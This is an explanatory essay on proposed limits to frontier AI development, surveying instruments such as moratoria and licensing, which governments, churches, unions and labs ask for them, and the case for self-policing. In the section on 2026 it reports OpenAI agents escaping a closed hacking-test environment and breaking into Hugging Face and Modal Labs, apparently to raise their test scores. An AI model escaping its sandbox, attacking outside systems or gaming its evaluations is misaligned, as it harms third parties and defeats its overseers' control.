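# Limits on AI Development: Who Proposes Them and Whether They Are Realistic

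## What counts as a limit on AI

A limit on AI is a rule that forbids, caps or delays the building, release or use of an AI system. A rule that only requires a company to report on its models does not count, because the company can keep building the same models. Governments can impose limits by law, companies can adopt their own, and countries can agree on them by treaty. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

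### Development, deployment and use

Development is training and improving a model. Deployment is putting it into operation, whether inside the company or in public. A use is a particular task someone gives it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has supported limits on all three.

The Future of Life Institute has proposed limits on both development and deployment. Its best-known proposal, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had just released. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market. Six months after the letter, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended a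 limit on deployment. Developers could still train any system, but they would need a licence to deploy a powerful one, and would get it only by proving the system safe, secure and ethical.

A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would be a limit on use. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that, at a New York forum it had sponsored with six governments and others, ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating one. Such an agreement would restrict what armies may do with AI, but it need not stop anyone from training a more capable model or from selling the same model for some other purpose.

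### The instruments, from promises to bans

Most proposals rely on one of eight instruments, or on a mixture of them. In rough order of strictness they are:

| Instrument | Who decides | What it forbids | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Whatever the company has promised not to do | The promise runs out, or the company drops it |
| Disclosure duty | A legislature or regulator | Keeping the required information secret; building and release stay free | Repeal |
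| Audit | An outside examiner, under a contract or a law | Nothing by itself; release or further training, where the rules demand a pass | A pass |
| Ban on uses | A legislature, or states by treaty | Named applications, whichever model lies behind them | Repeal |
| Licensing | A public authority | Training or releasing a covered model without approval | Approval, one model at a time |
| Pacing | Companies acting together, or governments | Raising capabilities faster than an agreed rate | Safety work catches up |
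| Moratorium | Governments, or companies acting together | A defined kind of development | A date or a condition |
| Prohibition | Governments | A defined kind of development | Nothing planned; lawmakers would have to reverse it |

The order is approximate because the details of a limit can change where it ranks. For example, a licensing authority that approves every application restricts less than a well-enforced ban on a single use.

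In November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, voluntarily committed to a slight limit on development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and finds it wholly inadequate. The commitment specifies what stops and when it resumes, but it depends entirely on Anthropic's willingness to keep it.

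Disclosure duties do not count as limits. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track how far AI has come in improving itself. This would give outsiders a good deal of information, but it would not slow development unless someone acted on it.

An audit counts as a limit only when a bad result blocks something. METR, a research institute that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An audit like this can inform the public even if it blocks nothing. When a bad result does block something, much depends on who controls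 the evidence.

People often confuse pacing with a moratorium, which stops training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By pacing, he means that training continues while companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

A moratorium and a prohibition can be hard to tell apart. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, now with more than 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across the board. The statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Those conditions formally make it a moratorium, but the statement gives no end date and doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions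 are met, so in practice it could last as long as any prohibition.

### The pause that did not happen

The 2023 letter was an early test of whether any laboratory would pause voluntarily. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures.

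No laboratory paused. As the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI companies acknowledged a possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" one might come. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed either. The institute could cite congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, which followed the letter but were not necessarily caused by it.

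Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to half of the letter. The signatories also wanted AI developers to help governments set up regulators, systems for tracking large concentrations of computing power, and liability rules, none of which required better models.

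### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The case for some kind of limit looked different three years later, partly because AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full form, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It said this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

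The partial form is well under way. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. At OpenAI, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) were working 3.1 days for every human workday by mid-August. In May, they were still working fewer total hours than the human staff.

These figures measure activity, which is a poor guide to progress. The agents' success rate is a better one. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. People still choose which problems to work on, and at Anthropic human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck.

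METR's study is the closest thing to an outside check. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate has a wide range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, a bill that takes two years to pass may come several generations of models too late.

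The other cause of alarm came in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They reached the open internet and broke into the systems of at least two outside companies, apparently to raise their test scores. The companies were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. OpenAI disclosed the break-ins on July 21, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident was first reported to involve one or two agents, but METR later investigated and put the number that attacked Hugging Face at roughly 700, over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

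Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but people were worried that the agents had attacked these companies without being asked to, and that so many of them had worked together. Equally important for the design of limits, the agents were taking a test inside OpenAI rather than serving customers, so a rule that covered only public release would not have applied to them.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its own for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened security. This came close to the kind of pause that no laboratory had undertaken in 2023. People inside the industry were also pressing for a broader response. Before the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers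 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### What would make a limit realistic

A limit can be wise and still have no chance. To count as realistic it should meet three conditions:

1. Someone with the power to impose the limit, or to carry it out, asks for it.
2. Its authors can define what it covers, and others can check whether developers comply.
3. It can win enough political support to pass, and keep enough to survive lobbying and a change of government.

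The 2023 letter did badly on all of them. It had tens of thousands of signatures, but no leading laboratory adopted its request, and none of the governments that were supposed to step in did so. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" had no unit, and the letter gave no way to measure a model's power before its training was finished. Later proposals often use a compute threshold instead, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

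Limits on AI are harder to define and check than they sound, as OpenAI's experience shows. On August 7 the company placed extra security restrictions on Astra, its newest model, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within the training work that OpenAI analysed. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed. This is one week at one company, but the same shift seems likely to happen elsewhere, because chips are expensive and flexible, and researchers will use them for other work if a rule covers only one model. Whoever writes a limit has to decide whether it is meant to hold back a particular model or to slow AI development as a whole.

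Anthropic argues that a credible pause across several companies and countries must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that each participant must be able to verify that the others have stopped. It also points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

The political obstacles come from both government and industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not. In the same article, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states.

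Bessent's objection rests on a prediction about what China would do, so it would be somewhat weaker if each country could check whether the other had stopped. Anthropic also makes its own restraint depend on verification. It expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

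## The claim that no mainstream institution asks for limits

Limits on AI may seem unrealistic because no major institution appears to ask for them. On this view, governments, churches, unions and AI companies all talk about managing AI, but none proposes that anyone stop building it. If that were true, limits would fail the first condition for being realistic, because nobody with the power to impose them would want to.

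### The claim, step by step

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman came close to making this claim in an October 2023 essay for Just Security, a law and policy journal. If general AI threatened humanity's existence, he wrote, one might expect calls for a ban like the one on human cloning. No major jurisdiction had imposed one, which he took as a sign that either the threat did not seem immediate or governments worried that a ban would merely push the research elsewhere.

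Chesterman was writing about what governments had imposed. The claim about what institutions propose goes further, and it has three parts:

1. A limit is a binding cap on what anyone may build or deploy.
2. Governments, parties, international bodies, companies, churches and unions propose only to manage AI.
3. Society therefore has no realistic limit on AI.

The argument was at its strongest between 2023 and 2025. Companies and governments had been publishing principles and frameworks for AI since about 2016, but very few would have stopped anyone from building anything. In 2021 every member state of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI. Control of the technology had meanwhile passed to companies. Chesterman noted that universities and other academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022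 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Small countries had little hope of setting rules for foreign companies, and larger ones feared driving the industry abroad. Chesterman concluded that the more leverage an actor had over AI, the less interest it had in regulating it. The failure of the 2023 pause letter fits this conclusion well.

Even then, the claim was roughly right about what governments had done but doubtful about what institutions wanted. Chesterman himself wanted red lines against weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the UN Secretary-General had endorsed the idea. Two months later, Pope Francis called for a binding treaty on AI.

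The first premise is stricter than it looks because it counts only a cap on what anyone may "build or deploy" as a limit. It leaves out company promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is fair because a company can drop them. But it also leaves out bans on particular uses, even though a treaty against autonomous weapons would bind the countries that joined it as firmly as any other treaty. Licensing is another hard case, because it sets no fixed ceiling. It seems reasonable to count both use bans and licensing as limits, as long as one keeps track of which proposals would affect development.

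The third step does not follow from the other two. Institutions can change their positions quickly. Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, was asking his rivals to slow down by September 2026. Even if the second premise were false, it would not follow that limits are realistic, because proposing a limit is not the same as imposing one. A pope can propose a treaty but cannot make a company obey it. The US Congress could cap AI development by law but has not. The US government's export controls on the advanced chips that China needs to train large models do impose a binding limit, but only on a rival's development.

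### What "mainstream" has to mean

If asking for a ban is enough to make an institution fringe, the claim is true by definition. But a single senator or campaign group should not be enough to refute it either.

Under a fairer definition, a mainstream institution governs or represents many people, or holds comparable economic power, and exists for some purpose other than campaigning about AI. Its position has to come from its leader or governing body, since a member who speaks alone does not commit the rest. This definition excludes the Future of Life Institute but includes the British government, the European Commission, the UN, the Catholic Church and the national trade unions. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren are mainstream politicians, but their proposals are not the position of Congress.

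The AI companies also pass this test, and by the end of November 2026 some of them were asking for binding limits. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to have the authority to block training or releases, and that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Taken at face value, these requests are enough to refute the second premise. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, since giants can afford the costs of compliance and startups cannot. Requests for limits from institutions with no AI models to sell would be stronger evidence against the claim.

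| Institution | What it asks for | What this would limit | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | A global pact on human control of AI | Nothing specific yet | A political agreement |
| European Commission | Talks with the laboratories on slowing down; proof of safety from companies operating in the EU | Development, if companies choose to slow; deployment in the EU | Talks voluntary; safety rules binding |
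| UN Secretary-General | Common baselines for frontier AI; a treaty on autonomous weapons | Use in weapons; development only if the baselines require it | The treaty would bind states that join |
| The Vatican, under Pope Francis | A treaty on AI; a ban on autonomous weapons | Use in weapons; development left vague | The treaty would bind states that join |
| US evangelical and interfaith groups | A prohibition on superintelligence, among 33 principles | Development | Would need a law |
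| US trade unions | The same 33 principles; consent for digital replicas | Development; use | Would need a law; the replica rules bind by contract |
| Scientific academies | Mostly evidence and advice | Nothing | Not binding |
| Speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly | A pause on advanced AI; a ban on superintelligence | Development | A treaty, a law or an executive order |

### Britain and the European Union

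The British government has spoken of limits on AI but has not yet proposed one. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of the world's largest economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

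*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails for the agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and is kept from bad actors.

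Only the first guardrail could become a limit on development, and only if the countries agreed on what should happen to a system that fails it. The guardrails on openness and independent checks amount to disclosure and auditing, and the last one is a general hope about how people will use AI. Burnham did not name a threshold, regulator or penalty.

Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI would be very strict if applied literally. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If nobody can show that humans would keep control of the next generation of models, the principle seems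 to forbid building that generation until somebody can, which would be a moratorium. Burnham did not draw this conclusion, and it is far from clear that the other G20 members would sign the pact if he did.

For now he relies on persuasion. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but companies can decline the offer. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic had decided not to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute. The G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block a declaration, and its declarations have no legal force. Burnham's government promises one binding law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with fines and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. But the bill regulates data centres and essential services such as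 water and energy to make them harder to attack. It would not stop AI developers from building models that are more capable of carrying out attacks.

The European Commission, by contrast, has binding powers but has responded to the calls for a slowdown by offering a meeting. On September 16, four days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, borrowed its central phrase in her annual State of the Union address. She argued that if the people developing the technology say it is time to slow down on self-improving models, Europe should say so too. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) sets out a plan to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts.

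Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, points out that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies, although the Commission can already enforce rules on the same models. Those powers come from the EU's AI Act and amount to a limit on deployment. Soon after Amodei's essay, The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported that companies must prove they comply with safety rules to operate in the region. This requirement can keep a model off the European market, but it does little to stop a company from training the model in California and using it there.

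Campaigners had mixed feelings about the speech. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who noted that von der Leyen had been direct about the risks. But he thought Brussels lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the strongest systems, and a credible answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under meaningful human control. The last criticism applies equally to Burnham's plan. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to loosen its digital rules.

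Some of the EU's most important governments are less willing to limit AI than Ursula von der Leyen is. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国AI巨头提议开发减速，欧洲同行和政界并不认同* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, quotes the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, who saw obvious self-interest in market leaders asking everyone behind them to slow down. Germany's digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop AI development while Europe was trying to become less dependent on foreign technology. New EU laws normally need the support of national governments, so this scepticism matters more than a sympathetic speech. Von der Leyen also said that Europe need not build the frontier technology to get the most value from it. If she is right, slower progress at the frontier would do Europe little harm, but France and Germany evidently still want to catch up.

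### The United Nations

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asks for a binding limit on one use of AI, but his requests on AI development are much vaguer. In November 2026 he repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that, for frontier models, he wants countries to agree on common baselines, methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand". Negotiators would decide whether those safeguards include a cap.

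The UN secretary-general has described how a slowdown would have to work but has stopped short of asking for one. In September he warned that isolated voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them and companies applied them unevenly, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that if people believe development should slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions". A few days later he told the General Assembly that the main threat was the absence of accountability and oversight rather than the technology itself, according to Moyo's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (2026).

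In the November speech, Guterres said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI should meet the same standard. In all those industries, regulators must approve a new aircraft, drug or reactor before it enters service, so if he meant the comparison literally, he was going further and asking for AI to be licensed.

The UN has also set up two bodies on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country take part in the discussion, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to give them all the same evidence. Guterres wants countries to use both to build cooperation. They could make a later agreement easier, since countries that disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on a threshold. But neither body can bind a government or a company.

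The Security Council does have the power to bind governments, and several technology executives asked it for help on September 23. Amodei told the council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it badly, and Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI." They were less precise about the remedy. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The first request would limit how AI is used, and the other two would prepare for a limit.

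The council's members were divided. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the executives were right and that governments could not ignore them. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the world must now regulate AI as it once regulated the atom, which is hard to reconcile with Lescure's comments five days earlier. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology and recommended open-source models, which are especially hard to restrict once people have downloaded them.

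The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. As long as the United States holds this position, the one UN body that could impose a limit will not do so.

### Churches, unions and academies

The Vatican asked for binding rules on AI well before the alarm of 2026. In his message for the World Day of Peace, published in December 2023, Pope Francis urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty to regulate the development and use of AI. Such a treaty could require anything from reporting to a ban, so this request alone does little to refute the claim. In June 2024 he was more specific, telling the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, that they should ultimately ban lethal autonomous weapons because no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That was a request for a binding limit on a use of AI from the head of one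 of the world's largest religious institutions.

Several American religious groups and unions have gone further and endorsed a limit on development. In March 2026 they joined a coalition that met in New Orleans to ratify *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles. One principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence, on much the same conditions as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. The religious endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The unions include the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and broadcasters. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, is represented by its Tech Institute, which is weaker evidence of the whole federation's position.

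It is harder to tell how much each of these organisations cares about that principle. Hardin (2026), who announced the declaration for the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, highlighted other parts of it: no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives whose AI does certain kinds of serious harm. A teachers' union may well have joined because of what chatbots do to children. The commitment can also be loose. When two members of Congress introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, another endorser, said they deserved credit and that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

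The coalition's polling has a similar weakness. In it, 83% of Americans agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI. But agreeing doesn't commit anyone to anything, and people who agree may differ completely on whether a company should stop training its next model. Burnham's pact is based on nearly the same sentence, which may be why Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could so easily endorse it on the day Burnham announced it.

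Unions can also impose limits without legislation. The contract that ended SAG-AFTRA's 2023 strike generally requires studios to get a performer's consent before creating and using a digital replica of that person. The contract was already in force when people were still claiming that nobody asked for more than principles. It is binding, though it covers only one industry and one kind of use.

The original claim is most accurate for scientific academies. They mostly offer evidence and advice, and no national academy is on the declaration's list of endorsing organisations. Scientists who want limits tend to sign as individuals. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the declaration, and five Nobel laureates were among the first signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Their signatures show that the idea is respectable among scientists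 but do not commit any academy.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The most visible demand for a limit came at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute hosted in Washington on September 15, 2026. Combs (2026) reports in *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* that the event, attended by several hundred people, urged policymakers to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". Its two star speakers were Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, who agree on little else.

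Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI needed stronger oversight but wanted different measures. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted Trump to slow AI down by executive order because he thought Congress would take too long to pass a law. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips. It would be difficult to negotiate the treaty while cutting off chips, since China would have less reason to sign with a country that was trying to shut it out of the technology. Warren backed a pause the next day.

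Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, then put the two aims into a bill. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI that would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. These limits on development would be binding, and one of the bill's sponsors leads a substantial group within the Democratic Party, but the bill is not the party's position. Ro Khanna, another prominent House Democrat, asked that same day for something much weaker, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

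Not every group that calls itself pro-human asks for a limit. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations, although Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is a co-founder of both. It lists its work as coordinating policy, designing safer and more open AI systems, bringing together countries other than the US and China, developing campaign messages, and creating demand for better products. None of this would cap what a company may build, so counting every organisation with "pro-human" in its name would overstate support for a ban.

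### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that no mainstream institution proposes any limit on AI is false. It was already false for limits on use by 2024, when Pope Francis asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. The evidence against it is newer and less solid for limits on development. National unions and religious associations have endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, but only as one of 33 principles. The frontier companies have made more detailed requests. Sacks is suspicious of their motives, but that does not change what they asked for. As of late 2026, the claim that nobody influential proposes to restrict AI development is several months out of date.

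The claim has held up much better in a narrower form, which is that no government with the power to restrain the leading developers has asked for a binding cap on how capable their models may become. The US administration rejected a pause at the UN. White reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American companies' warnings as "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down. Britain and the European Commission are more worried, but neither has said which systems it would forbid. Britain could at least start with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

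The claim also holds, with some exceptions, as a statement about what governments have imposed, which is the version closest to what Chesterman wrote. American export controls restrict Chinese developers, and European law keeps some products and uses off the market. But VandeHei and Allen noted on December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, that his appeal had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. The laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and their models were still getting more powerful.

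Chesterman's remark about leverage and interest explains much of this pattern. Most institutions that ask for the firmest limits would not have to carry them out. A union can endorse a prohibition on superintelligence without having to define the term, inspect data centres or answer to voters if China pulls ahead, but a government would have to do all three. The AI companies are the main exception, because they could slow down immediately and would bear much of the cost. They say they want the law to make everyone slow down.

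## The case for leaving limits to the companies

The Trump administration responded coolly to the AI companies' request for binding limits and would rather they restrained themselves. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House has also proposed legislation that would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

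Two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Vance said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse, as IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports. He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules, to "regulate smartly", and to stay ahead of China. Soon afterwards he told the laboratories not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). This is a serious point, because a company that believes its next model is dangerous can stop building it without a law.

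### What a delay would cost

Investors and writers who want faster progress think restraint is dangerous. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If better AI will one day cure diseases, people who die during a pause might have lived if development had continued. Trump makes a similar argument about prosperity. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

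By a rough calculation, a one-year delay in building more advanced AI could result in about 3.1 million deaths that the AI would have prevented. About 62 million people die each year, and the calculation assumes that the AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths and that the delay would postpone the whole benefit by a year. The delay could also reduce economic output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so if advanced AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, starting a year late would leave output about 1% lower in each later year, a loss of about $1.2 trillion a year at first.

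The 5% is a guess, and the estimate of lives lost rises or falls in proportion to it. It is also doubtful that a year's delay in training would postpone the medical benefits by a full year. Existing models would stay available during a pause, and much of what they can do is still unexplored. New drugs would still need clinical trials, and hospitals would still take years to adopt them. If a year's delay in training held up treatments by only three months, the estimate would fall to about 780,000 lives.

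That is still many people, and anyone who proposes a long pause should have an answer for them. But the argument only counts against rules that cause delay, not against a compulsory audit that examiners can carry out while training continues, or a fine for hiding an accident.

### Early rules and inside knowledge

Another argument for self-policing is that lawmakers who act early will aim at the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while the bill was under negotiation. Vance has compared the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to the authorities' response to COVID-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). He presumably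 meant that governments can do lasting damage when they act in a panic.

Companies can change their rules faster than a parliament can. That helps when they learn that a test is useless, but it also lets them drop a rule once it becomes expensive. AI progress is still speeding up, so waiting for the technology to settle down may mean waiting indefinitely.

The companies also know their systems best. Their staff work with a model for months before its release, have its training records and can change it. A regulator would have to hire from the same small group of specialists, usually at lower pay. But staff who know about a problem can't always get their employer to act on it. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside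 systems.

Defenders of self-policing reply that companies have to answer to customers, courts, investors and boards. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial argument when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Commercial pressure works well for faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files, but less well for harm to outsiders. OpenAI's customers could have kept using its products without noticing anything wrong while its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

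Courts can make a company pay the people it harms, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit, though a strong deterrent against causing $100 million in harm, is a weak one against causing a pandemic.

Investors are supposed to care about risks to the business. In its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and also laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions." That is to his credit, but it suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

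Boards have the most direct power. OpenAI's board tried to use it in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with its directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive but be unable to enforce its decision. It was an imperfect test of safety oversight, because the board had not accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model.

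### The White House accord

The Trump administration's main attempt to organise self-policing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

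The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company undertakes to do four things:

1. **Internal controls.** It will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company will also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
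2. **An empowered control team.** Staff inside the company will check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

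The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but committed to taking the steps either way.

The best part of the accord is that it covers training as well as deployment, so the promise about hacking would apply to break-ins like those in July. Four overlapping checks are also better than one, since an auditor may catch a fault that the control team misses.

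Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that the companies had given their word. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation and the president's goodwill but face no penalty under the accord. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might face a case under consumer-protection law, but only for the false claim.

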